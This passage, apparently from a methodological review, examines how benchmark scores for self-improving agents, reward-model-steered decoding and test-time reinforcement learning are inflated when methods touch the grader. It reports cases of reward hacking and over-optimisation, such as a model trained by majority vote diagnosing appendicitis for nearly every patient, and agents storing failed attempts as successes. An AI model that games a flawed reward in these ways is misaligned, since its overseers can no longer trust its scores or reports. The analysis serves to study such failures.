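Before the extra training, learning from the test stream adds at most two points. Without memory, the trained model's success rate was also 3 to 4 points higher than the original's. Most of OPD-Evolver's lead over the memory-free agent therefore comes from what it learned outside the test stream, and a smaller share comes from test feedback. Receiving test feedback also doesn't guarantee improvement. With a larger model, two rival memory methods scored 6.0 and 8.5 points lower on operating-system tasks than the same model without memory.

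*EvoWeave* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) never shows the agents r*. The method stores single operations, such as looking up a contact, with the conditions for using them, and joins them into sequences for new tasks. The benchmark's official evaluator runs after each episode, but its output goes only into the results table. For the success signal, a language model reads the record of the episode and judges whether the agent succeeded. Every method that needs such a signal gets it from the same judge.

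The judge will sometimes approve a failed attempt, and the agent may then store a faulty procedure. A deployed agent would face the same problem, so the results are a more realistic estimate of what users would get. Averaged over three models, EvoWeave completed 51.9% of AppWorld's normal tasks, compared with 44.9% without memory and 49.9% for ReasoningBank, the strongest competing method. On challenge tasks the figures were 28.0%, 23.0% and 26.3%. Memory clearly helped even though the agent had no access to the grader. EvoWeave's advantage over ReasoningBank is less certain, because its lead on both sets of tasks is smaller than the standard deviation for any of the three models.

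Both papers report online scores. *EvoDisco* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds a frozen evaluation. Its agent stores memory as a network of linked notes and learns when to merge, split, connect or relabel them. Each method goes through the learning stream once and may write to memory after every task. EvoDisco stops reorganising its notes after 80% of the stream but continues to add new ones. After the stream ends, all memory is frozen and the agents attempt a separate set of tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the seven methods, all using GPT-5-mini.

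| Benchmark | Score | No memory | RAG | MemP | EvoDisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Online | 56.7 | 60.8 | 68.9 | 77.7 |
| ALFWorld | Frozen | 52.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 88.6 |
| WebShop | Online | 32.2 | 29.8 | 31.4 | 32.8 |
| WebShop | Frozen | 32.5 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Operating system | Online | 67.7 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| Operating system | Frozen | 72.7 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 77.3 |
| Database | Online | 88.1 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 88.4 |
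| Database | Frozen | 84.9 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 87.1 |

RAG retrieves notes that resemble the current task, and MemP turns successful attempts into step-by-step procedures. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, EvoDisco beats the memory-free agent by 21 points online and by nearly 36 with frozen memory. An online score can understate what an agent has learned because it includes tasks attempted before the agent had learned much.

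On ALFWorld, EvoDisco solved 18 more of the 140 frozen-test tasks than MemP, which is strong evidence of learning that carries over to new tasks. On each of the other benchmarks, it leads the next-best method by only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. On the database tasks, RAG and MemP score more than 11 points below the agent with no memory once their notes are frozen, so some of the lessons they stored were harmful.

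### Repairing failures without generalising

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (October 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured both retries and frozen evaluation. They asked what an agent with no prior experience can learn from its failures alone.

A controller, the program that runs the experiment, receives the verifier's verdict on each task. If the agent failed, the controller passes the record of the attempt to the component that updates the memory. Otherwise, the memory stays unchanged. Neither the agent nor this component is given the verdict, the score or the correct solution, and neither is told that the controller is selecting failures. Both still receive information about what happened during the attempt, including error messages.

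The researchers tested three frameworks this way. ReasoningBank stores short pieces of advice and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. SkillOpt edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate validation set. Evo-Harness compiles general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task. Each framework ran with eight models on tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop, τ²-Bench (a customer-service benchmark) and WebArena (a set of working websites).

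To make failures common, the researchers built a separate stream for each model from tasks it had failed three times in a row. After each update, the agent used the new memory to retry the tasks that had produced that update, once each, which gave the source-task recovery rate. At intervals, the researchers also froze the memory and ran the agent on a fixed set of unseen tasks.

Agents recovered some of the source tasks, but their scores on unseen tasks rose little and sometimes fell. On the WebArena sites, agents using the ReasoningBank framework recovered between 3.5% and 15.4% of the source tasks, and most finished at or below their starting score on unseen tasks. On the Reddit-style forum, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered 11.1% of its source tasks, but its success rate on unseen tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B fell from 25.9% to 7.4%.

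These held-out sets are small. The forum has only 27 tasks, so the two drops amount to two and five tasks, each attempted once per checkpoint. There were also exceptions, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 points out of 100 on WebShop. The pattern is more convincing than any single result because it recurs across frameworks, models and environments. It also persisted when Zhao and colleagues extended the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks for three of the models.

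Part of the problem is that agents misread their failures. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps searching ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In the resulting memory entry, the agent described the exhaustive search as a success and recommended it for the future. Annotators found this kind of error in 41% of the ALFWorld updates they reviewed for Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank, and a wrong or invented cause of failure in 47%.

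Correct lessons didn't transfer much better. Keeping only the entries that people had verified modestly improved source-task recovery in all five configurations tested, but in four of them held-out scores ended no higher than with an empty memory. The verified lessons were often true but tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

### What changes when the verifier speaks

Using Qwen3.5-27B, Zhao and colleagues then showed the verifier's feedback to the agent and the updater. This feedback is much more detailed than a pass or fail. On τ²-Bench, it can include the action the agent should have taken, with the order number and the customer's new address. Held-out performance improved over the blind version, but the gains were limited. Letting the agent return to the environment to investigate a failure had a similarly modest effect, and doubling the extra steps from 10 to 20 added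 little.

Learning from successes helped much more than learning from failures, even when the verifier's feedback was hidden. On all four WebArena sites, agents that studied only successful attempts had the highest final scores on held-out tasks. The researchers suggest that a successful attempt shows a complete sequence of actions that works, while a failed one shows only what to avoid.

That explanation is plausible, but the two streams also contain different tasks. The model had solved the tasks in the success stream in all three attempts and failed those in the failure stream in all three. The success condition also uses r*. The agent never sees a verdict, but the controller uses verdicts to decide which attempts the agent may study, which a user without a verifier couldn't do. The mixed condition is closer to deployment because tasks are drawn at random and the agent learns from every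 outcome. It also improved on the starting score, though generally by less.

### Why a retry flatters the memory

Poor lessons don't fully explain the gap between recovery and held-out success, because a retry can also succeed by luck. Choosing tasks that the model has already failed several times reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If half of the candidate tasks are impossible for a model and it solves each of the others 30% of the time, a solvable task fails three preliminary attempts and then the attempt in the stream with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. Solvable tasks therefore make up 0.24/1.24, or about 19%, of those that reach a retry. An agent with a useless memory would then "recover" 0.19 × 0.3, or nearly 6%, of the retried tasks, which is within the range measured on WebArena. The proper control is to retry the same tasks with an empty memory. Zhao and colleagues include this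 control in their study of verified lessons, but not with the main recovery rates.

Retrying only failures also hides any damage to performance on tasks that the agent had already solved. In the notation used earlier for self-correction, the recovery rate measures f, the share of wrong answers that a method fixes, but not b, the share of right answers that it breaks. A held-out test includes both. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went from 15 solved forum tasks to 13, it must have failed at least two that it had solved before, whether because of its notes or by chance. A recovery rate would not count those failures.

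Finally, a note can solve the task it came from and still be useless on other tasks. The room in the statue example is the same on the retry, so "the statue is on shelf 1" would have saved the agent 20 steps, but only on that task. The verifier's feedback on τ²-Bench would make this even easier, because an agent that had stored the missing address could complete that order on a second attempt by copying it, without having learned how to handle the next customer's request. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the effect of the feedback only on unseen tasks.

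## Alignment methods graded by the reward model that steers them

No program can check whether a chatbot's response to most requests, such as a request for job interview advice, is good, so researchers train a reward model to imitate people's judgments. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the reward model to give that response the higher score. Developers then use the scores to align a language model, which here means making its responses more helpful and less harmful.

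The usual approach to alignment updates the language model's weights with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so that its responses score highly under the reward model. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and uses the reward model during generation, either to choose among finished responses, as in best-of-N, or to influence the choice of each word.

An alignment method steered by a reward model can fairly query that model on test prompts, because anyone who deploys the method deploys the reward model too. The method gains an unfair advantage when researchers also use that reward model to grade its responses, so that r and r* are the same.

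### The best of 16 responses

Suppose that a model's responses to a prompt vary in true quality, and that a reward model measures quality imperfectly. Put both quality and score on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5, a response with score s has

quality = 0.5s + error,

where the error averages zero at every score.

If a method draws 16 independent responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the score rises by an average of about 1.77 standard deviations, which is the expected maximum of 16 standard normal values. Quality rises by half as much, about 0.88.

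Best-of-16 would raise the average reward by 1.77 even if the reward model's scores had zero correlation with quality. Its choice of response would then be random with respect to quality. The average reward therefore does not show how well the reward model tracks quality.

Grading with the reward model can also put two methods in the wrong order. In a hypothetical rival system, a person picks the best of four responses by true quality. Quality rises by 1.03, which is more than best-of-16 achieved. The rival's reward-model score rises by only half of that, 0.51, because the correlation is symmetric. Best-of-16 therefore gets the higher reward-model score, 1.77 to 0.51, even though its responses are worse.

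The calculation assumes that the correlation holds among responses to the same prompt, and that quality rises linearly with the score. The second assumption is doubtful at high scores, where a response may stand out because the reward model has made a mistake. If expected quality instead rises by half a point per point of score up to 1.5, then falls at the same rate, a response that scores 1.77 would have an expected quality of 0.62 rather than 0.88. The best of 1,000 responses would score about 3.24 on average, and a response with that score would have an expected quality of −0.12, slightly worse than a random pick. When the score keeps rising while quality falls, this is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

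### Accuracy falls while the reward stays high

Huang, Block and colleagues (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025) demonstrated over-optimisation on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems whose correct answers provide an independent r*. They used the OASST reward model to choose among N responses from several language models. As N grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, but the reward model's scores for the chosen responses stayed high and so did not reveal the decline.

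Their theory explains why more samples can hurt. Let ε² be the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward over the language model's ordinary responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-N against a strong comparison system is at most about

C/N + √(Nε²),

where C is large if the language model seldom produces responses as good as the comparison system's. The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates.

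For example, suppose one response in 1,000 is nonsense to which the reward model gives its top score. Best-of-16 then submits nonsense 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 63% of the time, even though the reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses hasn't changed. The yes-or-no checkers discussed earlier limit how high accuracy can go, but a graded score can do more damage because best-of-N always submits the highest-scoring response.

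Huang, Block and colleagues proposed inference-time pessimism as a remedy. It chooses responses at random, favouring those with high scores, but limits how much more likely any response can become than it was under the original model. On GSM8K, accuracy no longer fell as N grew, and the estimated reward stopped rising beyond a certain point. Average reward would be a poor way to compare this method with best-of-N, because no method choosing from the same set of responses can get a higher reward-model score than best-of-N, which takes the top-scoring one.

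### ARGS and its average reward

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used average reward as a main measure in an early comparison of inference-time alignment with training. For each new token, ARGS takes the most likely candidates, usually ten, and has the reward model score the text so far with each candidate added. It picks the token with the highest value of

language-model score + w × reward-model score,

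where w controls the strength of the steering. With ten candidates, a response of 128 tokens requires 1,280 reward queries, compared with 16 for best-of-16.

The paper discloses that it uses the same reward model for decoding and grading. The table compares ARGS with PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

| Method | When it reads the grading reward model | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
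|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | On test prompts | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | During training | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | Never | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

Khanov and colleagues describe the average rewards of ARGS and PPO as comparable, which is reasonable for a gap of 0.10. But the PPO model responded to new prompts without access to the reward model that scored it. Using the reward model to choose among several PPO responses to each prompt would have raised PPO's average too, perhaps above that of ARGS.

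The other two measures don't involve the reward model. Diversity falls when a response repeats phrases, and coherence measures how similar the response is in meaning to the prompt. ARGS led on both, so it did not get its reward by repeating phrases or going off topic, although a varied and relevant response can still give bad advice.

GPT-4 served as an outside judge of overall quality. ARGS won or tied 72.33% of its comparisons with PPO, 64.33% with greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) and 54.33% with top-k sampling, a common way of choosing tokens at random. Counting ties as successes is generous, since two identical systems would each score above 50% if there were any ties. ARGS lost 27.67% of its comparisons with PPO, so it won more often than it lost unless ties made up over 44% of them. It lost 45.67% against top-k sampling, so it lost more often than it won if at least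 9% were ties. These results are therefore good evidence for ARGS over PPO but weak evidence for ARGS over ordinary sampling.

The paper's headline figure, a 19.56% improvement in average reward over greedy decoding, is also hard to interpret because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The model learns only from differences between scores. ARGS averaged 6.87, which puts greedy decoding at about 5.75. Subtracting 5 from every score would leave the ranking of responses unchanged but raise the improvement to about 150%.

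### The same methods under different judges

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures the advantage directly by grading the same methods with the steering reward model and with outside judges. Its method, CARDS, generates text one short segment at a time and tends to reject segments with low rewards. The table gives average scores for Llama-7B, a small and now old model, on prompts that test helpfulness and harmlessness.

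| Method | Steering reward model | GPT-4 | Claude-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.80 | 5.26 | 6.49 |
| PPO | 6.10 | 5.76 | 6.81 |
| DPO | 6.01 | 5.52 | 6.59 |
| RAIN | 7.56 | 5.84 | 6.77 |
| Best-of-N | 7.65 | 5.80 | 6.55 |
| ARGS | 7.85 | 5.82 | 6.68 |
| CARDS | 8.30 | 6.28 | 7.14 |

Under the steering reward model, best-of-N improves on the original model about six times as much as PPO does. Under GPT-4 the two improvements are almost equal, and under Claude-3 PPO's is much larger. ARGS scores well above PPO under the reward model but slightly below it under Claude-3. With a second language model, Mistral-7B, best-of-N raised the reward-model score from 5.05 to 7.61 but lowered the Claude-3 score from 7.89 to 7.79.

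Best-of-N, ARGS and CARDS, which all use the steering reward model on test prompts, rank in the same order under all three judges and for both language models. The reversals on Llama-7B involve methods that don't use that reward model at test time. RAIN, in which the language model evaluates its own text, scores lower than best-of-N and ARGS under the reward model but slightly higher than both under GPT-4 and Claude-3. The steering reward model was thus reasonably reliable for comparing the methods that use it at test time, but a poor guide to whether using it that way was better than training.

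Li and colleagues disclose that they grade with the same reward model they use for steering. They argue that other reward models may be uninformative because they encode slightly different preferences. This is fair if the aim is to score well on one particular reward model, but an improvement that disappears under slightly different preferences is of little use if the aim is to satisfy people.

### Helpfulness, harm and two kinds of judge

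More recent work often includes separate judges from the start. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, steer with two models, one that scores helpfulness (r) and one that scores harm (c). Their method, LARA, combines them into

r − λc,

and sets the safety weight λ so that average harm stays within a chosen budget. It estimates λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each.

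The steering models are the right graders for one claim, that the method met its budget, because the budget is a limit on the average of c. With a budget of −4 on the harm scale, best-of-20 averaged −3.50 when it ignored harm and −4.13 with a λ of about 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues used other judges for the separate question of whether the responses were actually safer.

They first graded the responses with a public reward model and a public cost model from the Beaver family. Among the inference-time methods for Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. With λ at zero, the responses were highly harmful. With λ at 2, they were less helpful and only marginally safer. Safe-RLHF, which trains the language model's weights, had the best balance overall.

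GPT-4o-mini then rated the same qualities from 1 to 10. The ranking of methods was broadly similar, with Safe-RLHF still first and ARGS still poor on helpfulness, but the ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with λ. Training therefore beats inference-time steering under both kinds of judge, but the benefit of calibrating λ for best-of-20, the paper's main idea, is clear only under the Beaver models.

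Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Across methods and settings, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, which suggests it was largely giving one overall rating twice. They recommend relying on the Beaver models. The explanation is plausible, but the Beaver models may share some of the steering models' preferences, because they come from PKU-Alignment, the group whose Safe-RLHF code and training procedure the study builds on. Human ratings of responses generated with λ at zero and at 0.6 would be the most useful further evidence.

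### An outside judge as an alarm

An outside judge can also reveal when a method has over-optimised for its reward model. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, introduce EntRGi, a method for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and gradually fill in the words. EntRGi calculates how changes to the model's word probabilities would affect the reward, and adjusts the probabilities to raise it. Because the method follows the reward model so closely, the researchers added a separate judge, LMUnit, to check for over-optimisation.

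The reward and the score from LMUnit, an outside judge, often show different amounts of improvement. On prompts from RM-Bench, at the higher of two randomness settings, EntRGi's best response averaged a reward of 5.70, compared with 5.11 for best-of-4. LMUnit's scores were 4.04 and 4.02, a difference within the reported uncertainty. On Reward-Bench-2, both measures were higher for EntRGi than for best-of-4, with the reward rising from 2.99 to 3.91 and LMUnit's score from 4.15 to 4.25. Both methods used the same reward model to pick from four responses, which makes this comparison fairer than one with a method that never uses the reward model.

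Tejaswi and colleagues varied the number of adjustments at each stage of writing. On Reward-Bench-2, the reward generally improved up to five adjustments, but LMUnit's score fell sharply beyond four. Tuning on the reward alone could have led them to choose five. They used three, which was within the range where both measures improved.

### Five rewards for the same answers

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues went further in changing the judge. They studied five methods that train a language model to make fewer false statements, each with its own reward. None of the methods uses a reward at test time, but the same question arises because each optimises a measure that could also be used to grade it. The researchers trained the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method and scored the responses under every reward.

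The table gives the difference from the untrained base model. Each reward has its own units, so only figures in the same column are comparable. The table omits the fifth method, FAITH, because its one-word answers made the length-adjusted scores meaningless.

| Responses from | FLAME reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | FactGRPO reward | FAITH reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | −0.09 | −0.25 | +0.050 | 0.000 | +2.16 |
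| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.026 | 0.000 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.004 | 0.000 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40 | −2.24 | −0.349 | +1.028 | −3.97 |

FactGRPO scores far higher than the other models under its own reward but lowest under the other four. Its lead comes mostly from formatting rather than factual accuracy, because its reward gives −1 to any response that lacks a required format, and every other model's responses lacked it.

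However, a method doesn't always have an advantage under its own reward. FLAME's responses scored below the base model's under the FLAME reward, and KnowRL's gain under the KnowRL reward was too small to be statistically significant. Another method's reward isn't necessarily a better measure, either. FLAME's responses scored above the base model's under the KnowRL and FAITH rewards, but FLAME did not significantly improve results on any of the study's four benchmarks.

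Changing the judge had less effect on the ranking where the differences between methods were large. Amatya and colleagues used GPT-4o and then the open model gpt-oss-120b to grade answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The change altered up to a third of the grades. FactAlign and FLAME, the top two methods, were about one point apart and swapped places. The base model, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH kept their order, and FactGRPO and FAITH remained more than 15 points below the base model.

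### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An outside judge is most useful if its errors are unrelated to the reward model's. In the earlier best-of-16 example, a judge whose scores also have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, but whose errors are independent of the reward model's, would show a score increase of 0.44, half of the 0.88 gain in quality. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the reward model's, the increase would be about 1.10. Quality is the same in both cases, so the extra 0.66 comes entirely from errors the two share.

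In the factuality study, FactGRPO's reward and VeriScore, the measure used to grade long answers, both depend mainly on how many of a response's claims have supporting evidence. Neither gives much weight to whether a claim answers the question. When asked for a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The factual part of its reward was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

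Amatya and colleagues therefore graded the long answers again after a language model had removed irrelevant claims. On general factual requests, the share of supported claims fell from 62.4% to 47.1% for FactGRPO and from 61.8% to 49.1% for the base model, so FactGRPO went from slightly ahead to slightly behind. On biographies, it went from slightly behind to slightly ahead. None of these differences between the two models is statistically significant. The filter also makes mistakes. Among the removed claims on which two human annotators agreed about relevance, they judged only 55% irrelevant.

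## Reinforcement learning on the test prompts themselves

Unlike best-of-N and the other steering methods, test-time reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, and it does so using the same questions on which researchers then evaluate the model. The meaning of the final score depends mostly on whether the reward comes from the model's own answers, the answer key, or a public scoring rule that is part of the task.

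### A majority vote as the label

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on benchmark questions without giving them any answers. In each round, the model answers a test question 64 times. A program takes the most common final answer as a provisional label. It keeps 32 of the responses for training and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then makes the responses that scored above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

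Training makes many passes through the benchmark. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, it made 80 passes, so the model wrote about 5,100 answers to each question before the final test.

The table gives the accuracy of a single answer, in per cent, before and after training on each benchmark's own questions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
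|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The reward is a proxy, because TTRL never checks an answer against the key. Anyone with a batch of unanswered questions and the hardware to train on them could use the method, so its scores are achievable in practice. But comparing them with a single answer from the original model overstates TTRL's advantage, because TTRL gets thousands of attempts. A better baseline is a majority vote over the original model's answers, which uses the same information without training.

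TTRL beat that baseline. On AMC, a single answer from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was over 20 points more accurate than a vote over 16 of its answers before training. Zuo and colleagues also report that the 7B model beat a vote over 64 answers by considerable margins. Brown and colleagues found that voting accuracy barely improves beyond 100 samples, so TTRL's larger number of attempts probably doesn't explain the difference. But the margin may be small on AIME 2024, where the majority label was right for 37% of questions when training began and the trained model scored 40.2%.

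Some of the improvement seems to have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 32.5% of those at level 4. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. A model that does worse on easy problems than on hard ones is probably failing for some reason other than difficulty, such as rambling until it reaches the token limit. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its answers to them averaged 624 tokens. At the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

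To find out what the true labels would add, Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the answer key as the reward, a run they label "RL (leakage)". TTRL's learning curve came close to that run's, so on this benchmark voting worked nearly as well as the answer key as a source of reward. MATH-500 is a favourable case for voting, however. The comparison would be more informative on AIME 2024, where most of the initial voted labels were wrong.

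Even a method that trains without labels can benefit from r* if its developers use test accuracy to decide when to stop training. Accuracy fluctuates between checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), so the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a 40% chance of solving each of 30 questions. With one answer per question, the best of the ten scores about 54% on average. With 16 answers per question, as in TTRL's main results, it scores about 43%.

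Zuo and colleagues write that three label-free measures inform their choice of checkpoint: the randomness of the output, the average reward and the share of responses that give the most common answer. They don't say whether they also used test accuracy to find training settings that worked. They show runs on AIME 2024 that failed with a different temperature or batch size, but the output in those runs also stayed highly random, which a developer could notice without the answer key.

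### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote is a good reward only on questions where the right answer is already the model's most common one. On those questions, drawing more samples reduces the risk that a wrong answer wins by chance. But if the model favours a wrong answer, more samples make that answer more likely to win. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. By their formula, if a model is right 30% of the time, the majority of 65 answers is wrong in more than 99% of cases. They add that identifying such errors generally requires outside supervision, because a confident mistake looks the same as a confident correct answer.

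*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. When that answer is wrong, each training update makes it more common and so more likely to win the next vote.

GRPO can speed this up, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out, because it measures each reward against the spread of rewards for that question. If a share f of the responses agrees with the label, each of them gets a weight of

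√((1 − f)/f).

Each response that gives the most common answer changes the model more when fewer responses agree. Its weight is 0.33 at f = 0.9 and 2.24 at f = 0.166, which was the average share of the most common answer for TTRL's base model on AIME 2024.

Zuo and colleagues argue that the rewards are much more accurate than the labels. On AIME 2024, 37% of the initial labels were right, but 92% of the rewards matched those that the answer key would have given. Even when a label is wrong, most wrong answers differ from it and are correctly rejected. They call this a "lucky hit", and it is the same effect as the "lucky reward" in TR-ICRL.

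The remaining errors do the most harm, however. Suppose that 12 of 64 responses answer 48, which is wrong, 8 answer 70, which is right, and the other 44 give scattered wrong answers. The reward is accurate for 44 of the 64 responses, or 69%. Yet the training encourages only the 12 responses that answered 48, and it discourages all 8 correct ones.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai et al., 2026) followed individual questions through TTRL training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of questions degraded, meaning the model could solve them at first but became less accurate on them. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.8% for the stronger Qwen3-4B.

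Llama's average accuracy on MATH-500 still rose, from 43.9% to 52.1%. An example with two questions shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers the first correctly 60% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and its most common answer to the second is wrong. If training continues until the model always gives its majority answer, its accuracy becomes 100% on the first question and 0% on the second. The average rises from 45% to 50%, but best-of-N with a reliable checker can no longer solve the second question, as it could have before training.

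Lin and colleagues call the headline gains largely an illusion of learning. This is fair if learning means solving new problems, but it understates how much users benefit when a model reliably gives an answer it used to give only sometimes. In the same study, Qwen3-4B rose from 52.9% to 89.1% on MATH-500 and did worse on very few questions.

Several groups have tried to limit the damage without the true labels. Lin and colleagues weaken or skip updates on questions where the leading answer shows signs of being wrong, such as changing often before it settled. This cut the share of degraded questions for Llama from 60.2% to 28.0%. Other methods train a checker to filter the labels, but *TRUER* (2026) points out that a checker trained on majority answers can reproduce the mistakes in those answers.

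A model can also maximise agreement without answering the question. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, ran TTRL on a small general-purpose model with MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of clinical cases. The trained model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. Giving every patient the same diagnosis earns the full reward from a majority vote, so the training exploited a flaw in the reward instead of improving the diagnoses.

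### What the true reward is worth

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, measured what a method loses when a vote replaces r*. ETS doesn't update the weights. It tries to sample directly from the model that reinforcement learning would ideally produce. The usual form of reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour, and theory gives an exact formula for the result. The ideal model's probability of giving a response is proportional to

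original probability × exp(reward/λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Li and colleagues use λ = 0.1. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, this multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^10, or about 22,000. A question that the original model answers correctly 1% of the time would then be answered correctly 99.6% of the time, so the ideal model is practically an oracle when the reward is r*. If the reward is a vote instead, the ideal model favours the most common answer just as strongly, whether or not that answer is right.

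ETS approximates this ideal by writing each response in stages. At each stage it drafts several continuations and completes each a few times. It then picks one continuation at random, favouring those whose completions earned high rewards. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, where the model scores 89.39% with a single ordinary answer per question.

| Reward | Best-of-N | ETS |
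|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 94.09 | 94.22 |
| Answer key | 98.10 | 97.57 |

Replacing the key with a vote lowers best-of-N's score by 4.0 points and ETS's by about 3.4. The vote preserves a little over half of the improvement over a single answer. ETS and best-of-N differ by only 0.1 to 0.5 points when they use the same reward, so the choice of method hardly matters by comparison. Comparing ETS using the key with best-of-N using a vote would have put ETS ahead by 3.5 points, almost all of it from the key. Li and colleagues avoid this mistake. They label the 98.10% as pass@N, and their method uses votes because reading the true reward during inference is impractical.

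Test accuracy may still have influenced Li and colleagues' main results, which give the best accuracy within a time limit. They use different temperatures and numbers of candidates for different benchmarks, and base these choices partly on experiments with the same benchmarks. They also varied the settings for best-of-N, so any benefit from tuning would inflate ETS's lead over a single answer more than its lead over best-of-N.

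### Training on the test answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained models on the test answers deliberately, to find out what benchmarks measure. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, rewarding correct answers in both cases. They then tested both copies on the test questions. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

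(score of test-trained copy − score of train-trained copy) / score of test-trained copy.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent. DeepScaler is a collection of mathematics problems, and HeadQA comes from Spanish medical exams.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
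| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

For a 3B model, the gaps ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%, and they stayed small with a second training algorithm, another model family and three further benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, produced gaps of 4.7% to 36.0%, but it also harmed the models. On MATH, even the 7B copy trained on the test questions scored 64.20%, below its score before fine-tuning.

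Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen test questions are no longer enough to show whether a method generalises, because training directly on those questions raises the score barely more than training on other questions does. This small gap can also be read more favourably, as evidence that the model has learned something that carries over to new questions of the same kind, which is what a held-out test set is meant to detect.

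A small gap doesn't show that the improvement extends to different kinds of question, and a further experiment suggests that it may not. Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model on 2,000 closely related problems. It gained 7.25 points on the most similar unseen problems but lost 2.5 points on the least similar. Each of these test sets had 80 problems, so the loss amounts to only two problems.

A small gap also doesn't show that access to r* on test prompts is harmless. Chen and colleagues treat the test-trained copy as an upper bound, but an oracle that selects answers using the answer key can do far better. Training on GSM8K's test answers raised their 7B model from 88.40% to 91.87%, while oracle selection raised Qwen3-8B from 89.39% to 98.10% in the ETS experiment.

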